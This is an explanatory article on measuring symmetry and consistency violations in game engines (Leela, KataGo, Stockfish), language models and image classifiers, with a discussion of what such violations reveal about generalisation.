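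Rotating images introduces a larger error. Unless the angle is a multiple of 90 degrees, software has to estimate the new pixel values from their neighbours, which slightly blurs the image. Schlesinger and colleagues measured this error without a network by comparing images with their rotated copies. The CKA shortfall was zero at quarter turns and about 0.0001 at the other angles they tried. At those other angles, a network built to respect 16 rotations had a shortfall about three times as large. Both shortfalls fell to zero on finer grids, so the pixel grid caused them. Between its 16 angles, the same network's shortfall reached 0.04, which is far too large for blur to explain. Chess and Go tests avoid this problem because their transformations only move pieces between squares or points.

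Random variation needs its own control, which is to run the same input several times. If each answer has random noise with variance s², the noise adds 2s² to the average squared gap between two versions of an input. The average squared gap between two runs on the same input is also 2s², so a tester can measure this amount and subtract it. The repeats must be fresh runs, since a program that returns a stored answer will seem to have no noise.

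Language models can answer the same question differently even at the setting meant to remove randomness. When Fluri and colleagues tested whether rewording a question changed a model's forecast, they also asked the identical question four times. Randomness accounted for less than 20% of the gaps above 0.2. For Leela, they turned off features that make results vary, such as parallel search, leaving only negligible randomness from the graphics processor.

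A game program's raw network is worth testing separately from its search. At one visit, Leela's evaluation involves essentially no looking ahead, so a violation points to the network. After hundreds of visits, the score also depends on which moves the search explored. In one of their tests, Fluri and colleagues found fewer inconsistencies as the number of visits increased. A tester who looks only at the final score could therefore underestimate the network's violations.

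Missing answers can distort the results too. One of Fluri and colleagues' tests asked language models whether a suspect should get bail, and a model could reply "undecided" instead of yes or no. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 pairs, 100 have a missing answer, and 45 of the other 900 are violations. Dropping the incomplete pairs gives a rate of 5%, but the rate over all 1,000 could be from 4.5% to 14.5%, depending on what the missing answers would have been. It is better to report refusals and failed calls separately. A model that answers one version of a question and refuses the other has also treated them differently.

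The measured failure rate also depends on the choice of inputs. Fluri and colleagues took 400,000 middlegame positions from master games. Because such positions rarely meet the conditions for testing rotations, they generated 200,000 random positions for that test, without pawns and with the same pieces on both sides. Natural positions show how often a program fails in ordinary use, while constructed ones can show how it behaves where the training data are thin. Mixing them would give a rate that describes neither case. Even a large sample can miss rare failures. Finding none in 400,000 random positions is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as about 1 in 130,000.

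### Boards that are their own mirror image

Some violations are visible in a single position. If a transformation g leaves the board x unchanged, then gx = x, and equivariance requires

f(x) = f(gx) = g f(x)

The policy must therefore have the same symmetry as the board, so it must give mirrored moves equal probabilities. The test needs only one run of the network, so random differences between runs cannot cause a mismatch. It doesn't work for the value output, which is a single score with nothing to compare it to.

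A test log from KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, shows such violations in a small network. The test settings turn off randomisation and an option that skips equivalent moves. On the empty board, the points Q3, R4, Q17 and C4 are equivalent because each is on the third line from one edge and the fourth from another. The network gave them probabilities of 8.99%, 8.90%, 8.73% and 8.60%.

The gaps were wider after a black stone on D4, which leaves the board symmetric about one diagonal. White's replies at R4 and D17 are mirror images, but they got 13.6% and 10.9%. Another mirrored pair, R16 and Q17, got 13.6% and 11.0%. After a search of ten visits, Black's estimated winning chance was 49.5% for R4 and 47.0% for D17. That comparison is less reliable because the search had visited R4 twice and D17 only once.

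The log also includes an empty board of 13 by 7 lines, on which the equivalent points D4 and K4 got 41.8% and 45.3%. With the board turned on its side, the corresponding points got 39.0% and 47.5%, though all four numbers should have been the same.

Players sometimes notice these mismatches. In *Minor AI Bug*, a thread on the forum of the Go server Online-Go, a player describes a computer review of an opening that was symmetric from top to bottom. The review rated a move at F17 as losing 0.1 and its mirror image at F3 as losing 0.3. For another mirrored pair, C14 and C6, the losses were 0.4 and 0.3. The numbers came from Leela Zero, another open-source Go program, after a search, so we can't tell from them how much of the difference came from the network. The game's history may also have contributed, because Leela Zero's network receives earlier boards as well as the current one. Those boards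 may not have been symmetric, since players place stones one at a time. The player suggested rotating and reflecting more complicated positions to see whether the differences grew.

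## Testing chess engines and language models, and finding the cause

The mismatches that the Online-Go player noticed could have come from the network, the search or the record of earlier moves. The cause is also unclear in larger experiments on chess engines and language models, and researchers disagree about what the violations mean. A mismatch caused by the search reveals little about what the network has learned, while one in the network itself may mean that the network will also make errors on other unfamiliar inputs.

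### Four checks on Leela

Fluri and colleagues checked Leela against four rules, two of which are symmetries. One involves rotating or reflecting a board that has no pawns or castling rights. The other is a colour swap, which exchanges the colours and reflects the board top to bottom.

The other two rules are metamorphic relations but not symmetries, because they compare positions one move apart. If a player has only one legal move, playing it cannot change who ought to win, so the score should stay the same. And if Leela plays the move it recommends, its score should barely change.

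Each score came from a search of 400 visits, enough for superhuman play. The real positions came from master games after move 15 and had at least ten pieces, while the constructed ones had eight.

| Check | Positions | Gap above 0.05 | Above 0.1 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotations and reflections | 200,000 constructed | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
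| Recommended move | 400,000 real | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced move | 400,000 real | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Colour swap | 400,000 real | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0% |

On Leela's scale from −1 to 1, a gap of 0.5 is half the distance between a draw and a win. Gaps that large occurred in about 180 of the 200,000 positions (0.09%), and in each of these at least one score is wrong by 0.25 or more.

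Such an error could lose a game. In one position from a master game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended moving a rook to e8. After that move, its estimate fell to 0%, because the move allowed White to checkmate.

### Why colour swaps rarely fail

Gaps above 0.05 were about fifty times as common for rotations and reflections as for colour swaps. Much of the difference is probably because Leela's network receives every board from the perspective of the player to move. A reply in Balaz's forum thread *Input planes for neural network* (2020) confirms this input format.

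In the source code of lczerolens, an independent library for studying these networks, the network's input is 112 grids, each of 8 by 8 numbers. For each board in the game's recent history, six grids mark the pieces of the player to move and another six mark the opponent's. The code also lists castling rights by player to move and opponent, and reflects the board top to bottom if Black is to move. A colour swap therefore changes only one of the 112 grids, the one that records whether Black is to move.

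This is a simple form of canonicalisation (converting every input to one standard version before the network sees it). If the network that Fluri and colleagues tested used this format, it had almost nothing to learn about colour swaps. The remaining 0.4% could come from the grid that records the colour, or from small rounding differences that the search amplified. The format doesn't make a rotated board look like the original, however, so the network has to learn that the two are equivalent.

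Two other differences between the tests might have widened the contrast. First, the rotation test recorded the largest of seven gaps, while the colour-swap test measured only one. This can't explain the whole contrast. If at least one of the seven gaps exceeds 0.05 in 20.2% of positions, the average rate for a single transformation must be at least 20.2%/7, or 2.9%, which is still about seven times the rate for colour swaps.

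Second, the positions were different. Leela's training probably included few boards like the constructed ones, so its evaluations of them may be poor in any orientation. Running the colour swap on the constructed positions as well would control for this.

As a partial control, Fluri and colleagues tested Stockfish on the same two sets of positions. Its evaluations differed by more than 0.05 for 25.0% of colour swaps but only 7.5% of rotations and reflections, the reverse of Leela's pattern. The two engines use different scales, so these percentages are not directly comparable with Leela's. But the reversal shows that the constructed positions don't produce more violations in every engine.

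### Searching longer, and searching for failures

More search made Leela more consistent, but slowly. Fluri and colleagues measured this in detail only for recommended moves. With one visit, 53.9% of positions had a gap above 0.05 and 3.2% had a gap above 0.5. With 100 visits, these rates fell to 31.5% and 0.07%, so even a short search removed nearly all the largest gaps. Going from 400 to 3,200 visits, an eightfold increase, made failures only 3 to 6.6 times rarer, depending on the threshold. If that trend continued, making gaps above 0.05 ten times rarer would take nearly eighty times as much search.

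More search seems to help even less with rotated and reflected boards. When the number of visits rose from 400 to 1,600, the share with gaps above 0.05 fell from 20.2% to 15.0% for constructed positions and from 19.5% to 10.5% for recommended moves. This may be because the search averages many evaluations from the same network. If the network misjudges one orientation throughout a line of play, its errors are all in the same direction, so averaging doesn't cancel them.

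Random sampling is also a poor way to find the worst failures. Fluri and colleagues therefore used a *genetic algorithm*, which improves a population of candidates by repeated selection and variation. They started with 1,000 random pawnless positions and measured how much a half-turn of each board changed its evaluation. The algorithm favoured the positions with the largest changes, exchanged pieces between pairs of them and made small random alterations, such as moving a piece to a neighbouring square. It ran for up to 20 generations, then restarted with new positions, and repeated this until it had examined 50,000 positions.

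At 1,600 visits, gaps above 0.5 appeared in 0.2% to 0.5% of these positions over three runs, compared with 0.05% of random positions. The paper reports up to nine times as many failures. One run produced a gap above 1, larger than any found by random sampling at that number of visits. The exact counts are hard to interpret because positions descended from the same ancestor may share a single error. But an opponent needs only one weakness that works, so a low failure rate on random positions gives little protection against a targeted search.

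### The dispute over Stockfish

Méndez, Benito Parejo and Núñez García (2023), in *Metamorphic testing of chess engines*, tested Stockfish 15 on more than 40,000 positions. They found deviations from every relation they tried, including reflections and colour swaps, and presented this as evidence of faults in the program. Stockfish searched to a *depth* of 10, or about ten single moves ahead, five by each side.

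Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, first reproduced these results and then changed the conditions. Following the original study, they counted a pair of scores x and y as a violation only if the gap was large in both absolute and relative terms. The relative gap is

|x − y| / (|x| + |y|)

Scores of 50 and 150 *centipawns* (hundredths of a pawn) are 100 apart and have a relative gap of 0.5. Scores of 1,000 and 1,100 are also 100 apart, but their relative gap is only 0.05, and both mean that the same player is winning easily. At depth 10, 31% of colour-swapped pairs differed by more than 10 centipawns and had a relative gap above 0.05. For 10% of pairs, the difference was more than 100 centipawns and the relative gap was above 0.5.

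Martin and colleagues suspected that depth 10 was too shallow and that the positions were too artificial, since many were random and others were endgames or checkmate puzzles. But on the original positions, searching to depth 15 or 20 raised the failure rate for colour swaps by an average of 6.9 percentage points across the thresholds, and lowered it by only 1.9 points for left-right reflections. At depth 10, using only the positions from real games barely changed the average for colour swaps, though large gaps became much rarer.

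Both changes together had a much larger effect. On the real positions, increasing the search depth from 10 to 20 cut the colour-swap failure rate by an average of 7.7 percentage points. Martin and colleagues then collected 21,000 positions from games on Lichess, an online chess server. At depth 20, left-right reflections failed in 3.4% of cases on average, and almost never by more than 30 centipawns.

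The gap does not shrink steadily as search depth increases. In a position from one of Magnus Carlsen's games, Stockfish at depth 20 gave White an advantage of 0.66 pawns. After a colour swap, it gave Black an advantage of 2.17 pawns, though the two numbers should have matched. With thresholds of 25 centipawns and 0.25, the relation held at every depth from 12 to 19, failed at 20 and held again at 21. A test at one depth can therefore miss a violation or make a temporary fluctuation look permanent.

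Martin and colleagues also report that every position has a depth beyond which violations stop. They checked this on 200 realistic positions, letting Stockfish search each for up to 15 minutes. This shows only that the scores had come to agree by the greatest depths reached. The scores could differ again in a deeper search, although a search that reached the end of every line would have to give both boards the same score.

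The many colour-swap gaps that Fluri and colleagues found in Stockfish on positions from real games don't necessarily conflict with this, because a gap of 0.05 on their scale can be small in centipawns and their searches were short. They limited Stockfish to 81,000 positions so that its strength would match Leela's at 400 visits. According to cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021), Stockfish can examine 50 million positions per second, so at that speed such a search would take less than two milliseconds.

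### What move order explains

Stockfish uses *alpha–beta pruning* to avoid examining moves that cannot affect its decision. Suppose it has found a move that gives White at least an equal game. If a second move allows Black a reply that leaves White worse off, Stockfish can reject the second move without looking at Black's other replies. In the textbook version, move order affects the amount of work but not the final score. Stockfish takes further shortcuts, such as looking less deeply at moves late in the list, so a different order can produce a different score.

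Stockfish initially lists moves in an order that depends on the squares involved, so reflecting the board changes the order. For example, a pawn move from c3 to c4 becomes f3 to f4 after a left-right reflection, and may appear at a different place in the list.

To test this explanation, Martin and colleagues modified Stockfish to list corresponding moves in the same order on both boards. They counted a difference as explained if it then fell to exactly zero.

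| Positions | Depth | Colour-swap differences explained | Left-right differences explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10 | 95.4% | 95.4% |
| Random | 20 | 10.0% | 9.7% |
| Lichess games, no castling | 10 | 64.5% | 67.8% |
| Lichess games, no castling | 20 | 4.9% | 5.4% |

Martin and colleagues call the discrepancies a "feature, not bug". They argue that any order is as good as another before the search has gathered information, and that making the order symmetric would use extra computing time without making Stockfish play better. The experiment strongly supports their account of the cause at depth 10, at least for random positions.

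The evidence that move order is the cause is much weaker at depth 20. Requiring a difference of exactly zero is strict, because a deep search gives a tiny change many chances to alter the result. But even when Martin and colleagues accepted any remaining difference below 0.4 pawns, move order explained only about half the cases.

Some of the largest differences arose when Stockfish found a forced checkmate on one board but not the other. This happened in over 3% of random positions and 0.4% of Lichess positions at depth 20. Matching the move order brought the scores within 0.4 of a pawn in about 45% of these random cases and 60% of the Lichess cases. Martin and colleagues could not explain the large differences that remained, in roughly 2% of random positions and 0.2% of Lichess positions. In a sample of these, one player usually seemed to be winning easily, so the missed checkmate might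 not have changed the result.

The unexplained differences probably come from the search too. The reflections built into Stockfish's input should make both symmetries in the table hold almost exactly in the network itself, for the same reason that colour swaps hold in Leela's. Martin and colleagues equalised only the initial list of moves, so other parts of the search could still differ. For example, a reflection can change which entries overwrite each other in the table of stored positions. Comparing the network's scores without any search would test this directly.

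But a score can be wrong even if the code works as its programmers intended. Carlsen's position cannot be worth both 0.66 and 2.17 pawns to the same player, so anyone who stopped at depth 20 could have received a badly misleading score. Fluri and colleagues are concerned with errors of this kind, whether or not a programmer ought to change the code. Martin and colleagues interviewed four titled players, who said that depth 10 was too shallow for any use. One of them said that an advantage of 0.3 pawns can be significant in a quiet position. For such a user, a gap that disappears at depth 30 still matters if the analysis stops at depth 20.

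The verdict means that these violations alone don't show what the network has learned. If the order of a list causes a gap, the gap is not evidence that the network has learned patterns tied to one side of the board.

Symmetry violations can also occur without learning. Fluri and colleagues tested a version of Stockfish that scores positions with rules written by chess experts. When it examined about as many positions as the neural version, 25.9% of rotated and reflected boards had gaps above 0.05, compared with 7.5% for the neural version. The rule-based version's rate fell to 3.7% when it examined 4.1 million positions, enough to match Leela's strength. They took this as slight evidence that more search improves consistency more than a better evaluation does.

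### Language models

A language model receives a chess position as text, so it has to work out where the pieces are before it can judge who is winning. Other tasks pose a similar problem because the same question can be worded in many ways. Fluri and colleagues tested two models from 2023 on forecasting questions, using three rewordings of each question. The forecasts for equivalent questions differed by more than 0.2 in 30.8% of cases for GPT-3.5-turbo and 12.5% for GPT-4.

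They also checked that the probabilities of an event happening and not happening added up to 1. GPT-4's sum was off by more than 0.2 in 10.9% of cases. When they told it to write down the opposite question and answer both together, that rate fell to 2.9%, but the failure rate for rewordings rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. The rewording test had 104 questions, so the rise amounts to about five questions and could be chance, but there was no sign that making GPT-4 more consistent on one rule made it more consistent on the other. Telling GPT-4 to restate each question in a standard wording first didn't help with rewordings either.

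As with Leela, choosing the inputs carefully exposed more failures. Fluri and colleagues tested a model that predicts whether a court will find a human rights violation. Rewording a randomly chosen fact rarely changed the model's prediction, but rewording the fact it gave the most weight reversed half of its predictions that there was no violation.

Hu and colleagues used chess symmetries to test six language models in late 2025. They described each position in a standard notation that lists the pieces row by row, starting from Black's side, and asked the models for a score in centipawns. One test used 500 pawnless positions and the same positions rotated 180 degrees. They counted a pair of scores as consistent if they were within 300 centipawns of each other, roughly the value of a knight or bishop.

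Even with this generous limit, no model was consistent on more than 10.6% of the pairs, and the worst managed 1.6%. The average gap gives a misleading impression of how the models compare, because it includes only pairs in which both answers were ordinary scores:

| Model | Pairs included | Pairs left out | Mean gap (centipawns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 366 | 134 | 2,531 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 104 | 396 | 1,047 |
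| DeepSeek Chat | 32 | 468 | 997 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 450 | 855 |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 87 | 413 | 726 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48 | 452 | 627 |

GPT-5.1 looks by far the worst on mean gap, mainly because it usually gave both boards ordinary scores, so its failures stayed in the average. In 352 of its 366 pairs, the scores were more than 300 centipawns apart. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the smallest mean gap, but that average excludes 274 pairs in which it gave at least one board a score that meant a forced checkmate. Stockfish had found no forced checkmate in any of these positions at depth 10. Kimi K2 Turbo and Grok 4.1 Fast mostly left at least one of the two boards without a score. Some of Kimi's scores are missing because rate limits made calls fail, which is not evidence of inconsistency.

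Many scores were missing because a model called a legal position illegal. Together, the six models gave no score for 1,367 rotated positions, compared with 355 of the same positions before rotation. In 1,324 of the refusals on rotated boards, the model called the position illegal or impossible. In 818, the stated reason was that one side had more than one king, although every one of these boards had exactly one king of each colour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, reported White kings on both d1 and e1.

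These models had misread the text. The half-turn usually puts White's king at the top of the board, where Black's king normally stands, and reverses the order of the piece list. Hu and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to read the notation in its usual form from ordinary game records. The models also made the opposite mistake of accepting illegal positions. DeepSeek Chat scored 279 of 500 such positions, though Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 96% of them.

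Misreading the board may not explain GPT-5.1's 352 conflicting pairs, because a number alone doesn't show whether the model misplaced a piece or misjudged a board it had read correctly. Hu and colleagues also used strange positions, made by playing random moves from the start of a game and then removing all the pawns, so part of the difficulty may be unrelated to rotation.

In 223 of the 500 pairs, the positions were also not exactly equivalent, because the original had castling rights that the rotated one lacked. That leaves 277 strictly valid pairs. The best model was consistent on 53 of the 500 pairs, so even if all 53 were strictly valid, its consistency rate on the valid pairs was at most 19%. The castling problem therefore cannot explain the overall failure.

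It is harder to dismiss for left-right reflections, where 349 of the 500 originals had castling rights. The models did much better on this test, with DeepSeek Chat consistent on 76% of pairs and GPT-5.1 on 73%. A left-right reflection keeps the rows of text in place and reverses only the order within each row, which may make the reflected position easier to read.

Only Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned before answering, but it produced ordinary scores for both boards in only 50 rotated pairs. Across all the tests, 144 of its calls reached the output length limit without answering. It differs from the other models in too many ways to isolate the effect of reasoning, which would require running one model with reasoning on and off. The results are from 2025 models and may not apply to later ones, particularly those that can write out the board and check it before answering.

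### Tracing a gap to its cause

Once a tester has confirmed that two inputs are equivalent, a gap between their outputs has four main possible causes: random noise, the search, the reading of the input and the learned evaluation. It helps to check them in that order, because each check makes the next easier to interpret.

Noise is the first cause to check because it can be measured by simply repeating runs on the same board. Martin and colleagues ruled it out by running Stockfish on a single processor thread, which gave identical results each time. Hu and colleagues queried each input only once, so they cannot tell how much of a small gap was noise, but noise is unlikely to explain hundreds of invented kings.

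The tester can check the search by switching it off and comparing the network's scores for the two boards. If these scores agree but the scores after a search do not, the search has created the gap. The tester can then equalise the order of moves, as Martin and colleagues did, to find which part of the search is responsible. If the network's scores already disagree, the cause is in the network or its input, and repeating the test at several depths shows whether the search removes the gap or makes it worse. Fluri and colleagues report one-visit results for recommended moves but not for rotations, so their figures don't show how much of the 20.2% came from the network alone.

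The next step is to check the network's input. For a game program, the tester can print the numbers that encode each board and compare them after undoing the transformation. Any input that still differs may be causing the gap, so the tester can set it to the same value on both boards and run the network again. With Leela, that would mean giving the grid that records Black's turn the same value for both positions in a colour-swapped pair. If the gap vanished, the network must have been using the player's colour as a clue.

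With a language model, the tester can ask for the piece on every square before asking for a score. If the list is wrong, the model has misread the board. The tester can then supply a correct list in plain words and ask again to see whether the misreading caused the gap. Hu and colleagues included such descriptions in another test, in which GPT-5.1 gave consistent scores for the two formats in 97.4% of cases. But they used them only for ordinary positions from early in real games. Using them for the rotated boards too would help to separate misreading from poor judgement.

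Any remaining violations probably come from the learned evaluation, but elimination alone is weak evidence, because the tester may have overlooked another cause. A stronger test uses positions whose correct result is known. *Tablebases* are files that record the result of best play for every chess position with up to seven pieces. The constructed positions that Fluri and colleagues used had eight, so removing one piece would let a tester check which of the two boards Leela had misjudged. If the network has learned patterns tied to the usual orientation, its errors should be larger when the kings stand on unfamiliar sides of the board. If the errors are equally large in every orientation, the network is unreliable in these positions whatever the orientation.

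## What violations say about performance on new data

If a violation comes from what the network has learned, it may be a sign that the network will also do badly on data unlike its training examples. Most of the evidence on this comes from image recognition, where researchers can compare many models on photographs whose correct labels they know.

### Accurate models tend to be consistent

In *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022) tested 150 models that classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard labelled collection. They rotated each test image by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and compared each model's answers with its answer for the original. In a second test, they removed the colour instead.

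Their measure, *effective invariance*, is zero if a model gives the two images different labels. If the labels agree, it is

EI = √(pq)

where p and q are the probabilities that the model gives to that label on the original and on the altered image. A model that answers "cat" with probabilities of 90% and 80% gets 0.85. Averaging over all the test images gives one number for the model.

Deng and colleagues compared this number with accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on seven sets unlike the training data, including sketches, blurred photographs and artworks. The correlation across models was above 0.88 on every set for rotation and above 0.84 for removing colour, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Individual models also did better on the kinds of images on which they were more consistent, with a correlation above 0.90 across many types of corrupted photograph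 for each of six classifiers. A tester might therefore be able to rank models, or predict which kinds of images a model will do badly on, without knowing any correct labels.

Arithmetic explains part of this. If a model is right on 95% of the original images and 90% of the rotated ones, it is right on both versions at least 85% of the time, so its two labels must agree at least that often. A model that is accurate in every orientation therefore has to be consistent, but a consistent model may be inaccurate, since it can give both versions the same wrong label.

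The correlation with accuracy also depends on how invariance is measured. If a model gives identical probabilities to both images but its top label gets only 30%, its effective invariance is 0.3, even though it has not violated the symmetry. Deng and colleagues designed the measure this way because they don't think a model with low confidence should count as highly invariant. When they instead used Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures only how much the two lists of probabilities differ, the correlation with accuracy was −0.86 on ordinary photographs, negative because a larger divergence means less consistency. On three of the unusual sets, it was between −0.30 and 0.13, too weak to be useful. Models tend to spread their probability over many labels when images are hard, so the two lists can be similar even if the top labels differ.

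Confidence alone didn't predict accuracy well on the unusual sets either, and checking only whether the label stayed the same worked less well than effective invariance. The strong correlation is therefore between accuracy and a combination of consistency and confidence, so a tester who measures only the size of violations shouldn't expect to find the same correlation.

### Small shifts and rotations

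Azulay and Weiss (2018) found that making the same imperceptible change to every image fooled image classifiers 30% of the time (*Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*).

Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, tested later models with shifts like those from a slight turn of the camera. One column of pixels leaves the picture on one side and a new column enters on the other. For each image, they looked for a one-pixel shift that would change the model's output:

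| Model | Accuracy | Label survives every one-pixel shift | Closest match survives every one-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 86.5% | 46.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.5% | 94.4% | 65.6% |
| DINOv2 | 84.1% | 93.5% | 62.4% |
| AFC | 74.9% | 97.3% | 89.8% |

The last column reports a test of the numbers a network uses to represent an image internally. Shifman and Weiss used these numbers to find the most similar picture among 1,300 of the same class, then checked whether shifting the image changed the match. The test is strict because several pictures may be almost equally similar, so a tiny change in the numbers can change which one is closest. DINOv2 kept the same match for 62.4% of images, and a changed match for the other 37.6% doesn't mean that their representations are badly wrong.

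AFC is a network designed to be unaffected by shifts that wrap around the edges of the image. It is the most consistent model in the table but the least accurate, so it doesn't fit the pattern that Deng and colleagues found. They had warned that networks designed to be invariant might not fit it.

Models that answer questions about pictures have similar problems. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, asked one model whether a picture contained two monarch butterflies, and shifting the picture by two pixels changed its answer from yes to no. Sideways shifts of up to 16 pixels changed 8% of GPT-4o's answers, and for 19% of the images at least one shift changed the answer. The figures for Gemini 2.0 Flash were 7% and 17%. Turning the picture by 30 degrees in either direction changed 8% of each model's answers. These models are old by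 now, and newer ones may do better. Changing the architecture may also help. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) describes a vision transformer, redesigned to reduce aliasing, that was less affected by realistic shifts than several standard ones.

### Is inconsistency the cause?

Rosenfeld and colleagues also found that models were far more likely to be right when their answers stayed the same under these small changes. The stability of small open models' answers even predicted whether much larger closed models would be correct. Instability in one model can't cause errors in another, so a more likely explanation is that some questions are hard for every model and this difficulty causes both. If so, a violation is a useful warning that an answer may be wrong, but removing the violation might only make a wrong answer more stable.

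Researchers have to change a network's consistency to find out whether consistency itself improves accuracy. In an early experiment of this kind, *A Generalization Theory based on Independent and Task-Identically Distributed Assumption* (2019) compared networks with different levels of invariance to irrelevant features. The more invariant networks made fewer errors on test data.

The relationship between invariance and accuracy may also depend on how a model becomes invariant. Deng and colleagues compared 14 versions of ResNet-50 trained with strong data augmentation to three trained on more photographs. On most of the test sets, both groups followed the usual relationship. But on photographs chosen because an earlier network had misclassified them, only the versions trained on more photographs did.

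In *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) came closer to isolating the cause. They used images of handwritten Japanese characters in 49 classes and rotated each image once by a random angle. They then removed examples until the largest class had 4,828 and the smallest had 5. The trained networks' predictions stayed fairly stable when images from the large classes were rotated further, but not when images from the small classes were. Changes in background brightness and stroke thickness produced the same pattern.

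The small classes had fewer characters as well as fewer rotations, so Zhou and colleagues ran a control in which every class had the same number of original characters and the larger classes only had more transformed copies. The pattern remained. What the networks learned from thousands of rotated characters carried over poorly to the smaller classes.

Zhou and colleagues then trained a second model to imitate the changes in brightness and thickness, and used it to make new versions of images from the small classes. Classifiers trained on these images became more accurate, and more invariant on the small classes. This is better evidence that invariance improves accuracy than a correlation across models. But the new images also made the training data more varied, which might have improved accuracy in other ways.

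### Learning a symmetry for some classes and not others

Azulay and Weiss distinguish full from partial invariance to shifts. A fully invariant system gives the same output for any pattern and its shifted copy, while a partially invariant one does so only for patterns similar to those in its training data. A tester who uses only such patterns can't tell the two systems apart.

Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, designed an experiment to test whether a network has learned rotation as a general rule. They made eight versions of each handwritten digit in MNIST, turned by multiples of 45 degrees. The training set had all eight versions for nine of the ten digits, but lacked the upright version of the tenth, say 5. A network that had learned the rule would recognise an upright 5, because it had seen 5s at the seven other angles and every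 other digit at all eight.

Three standard kinds of network did well on new images of the kinds they had trained on, but much worse on the upright digit left out of training. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data didn't help. Perin and Deny repeated the experiment with each digit in turn. The test is slightly unfair for 6 and 9, because each looks like the other upside down.

Their explanation starts from an idealised network with infinitely wide layers. Under certain conditions, training such a network is equivalent to *kernel regression*, which predicts a new input's label by combining the training labels according to how similar the inputs are. The measure of similarity, called the *kernel*, depends on the network's architecture and doesn't change during training.

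Suppose two classes, A and B, each contain one image and N rotated versions of it. The A images have the label +1, the B images have the label −1, and all the images form a circle in which the two classes alternate.

1. Assume that the similarity of two images depends only on how many places apart they are in the circle. In the table K of all the similarities, each row is then the row above shifted by one place.
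2. For a table like this, any regular wave around the circle is an eigenvector, which means that multiplying it by K only changes its size. The factor by which the size changes is the wave's eigenvalue, λ.
3. The labels +1, −1, +1, −1 are themselves such a wave, the one that alternates fastest. Call its eigenvalue λ_N.
4. Now remove image i and predict its label from the others. A standard formula gives the size of the error as that of entry i of K⁻¹y divided by the i-th diagonal entry of K⁻¹, where y is the list of labels. Because y is an eigenvector, K⁻¹y is just y/λ_N. Every diagonal entry of K⁻¹ equals the average of 1/λ over all the waves.

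The error is therefore

error = (1/λ_N) / (average of 1/λ)

The correct label is +1 or −1, so the prediction has the right sign if the error is less than 1. In the smallest example, each class has two versions. If every image has a similarity of 1 with itself, the result depends on two other similarities:

| Similarity to the other version of the same class | Similarity to each image of the other class | Error | Predicted class |
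|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.51 | Wrong |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.95 | Barely right |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.43 | Right |

In the first row, the four eigenvalues are 2.2, 0.8, 0.8 and λ_N = 0.2. The missing image resembles the wrong class more than its own, so the prediction is wrong. It becomes right if the classes look less alike (second row) or if the versions of the same image look more alike (third row).

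In all three cases, the network has a complete set of rotations for the other class but cannot use them to learn a general rule about rotation. Those images affect the prediction only through their visual similarity to other images. This also explains why finer rotation steps helped in the MNIST experiment. They made the neighbours of the missing version look more like it, so the network could fill the small gap without learning the general rule.

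Versions of different digits don't alternate at equal distances, so Perin and Deny averaged the entries of K to impose that pattern. On pairs of digits, the errors calculated this way still tracked the exact kernel calculation and roughly matched those of ordinary trained networks. With 13 images per class, the formula predicted which datasets were harder but not how large the errors would be. The main limitation is that the kernel is fixed, whereas practical networks can learn new features and so change which inputs they treat as similar. Perin and Deny don't rule out that some could learn a symmetry properly.

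Leela might likewise satisfy a symmetry in the positions it has processed most often but break it in rare ones. This is another reason to report violation rates for common and rare positions separately.

### How a transformer can go beyond its examples

Santos-Escriche and colleagues found that a small transformer can learn some symmetries well enough to respect them outside its training range. Their network had about 51,000 weights and classified three-dimensional objects, each described by the coordinates of 1,024 points on its surface. They trained it on transformed copies of each object and varied the number of copies.

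The network learned to ignore shifts and changes of size from few randomly transformed copies, and rotations from somewhat more. Combinations of these changes were harder to learn, possibly because they can vary in more ways. In three dimensions, shifts and rotations each have three independent parameters. A combination of the two has six, so the same number of copies covers the possibilities more thinly.

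General linear maps, which can also stretch and slant an object, were harder still. To ensure these were valid symmetries, Santos-Escriche and colleagues used five kinds of shape that differ in properties stretching doesn't change, such as the number of holes. Even with many transformed copies, the network was less accurate and less consistent than it was for shifts, rotations and changes of size.

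They then tested networks on larger transformations than any in the training set. They trained one network on rotations of less than 90 degrees and tested it on rotations of 90 to 180 degrees. They trained another on enlargements of up to 1.5 times and tested it on 1.5 to 2 times, and trained a third on shifts of up to 1.5 units and tested it on 1.5 to 3 units. Much of the learned invariance carried over to the larger transformations, though less of it did for shifts.

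The explanation they propose involves *attention*, the part of a transformer that lets each point gather information from the others. Point i gives point j a score of

xᵢᵀBxⱼ

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the points' features and B is a table of learned weights. The network then converts the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. If B is a multiple of the identity matrix, the score is proportional to the dot product of the two points, which depends only on their lengths and the angle between them. Rotations and reflections change neither, so they leave the attention weights unchanged. Stretching changes both, which may be why general linear maps are harder to learn.

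B does not need to have exactly this form, because the attention weights depend only on the differences between a point's scores. In the trained networks, the attention weights hardly changed when an object rotated.

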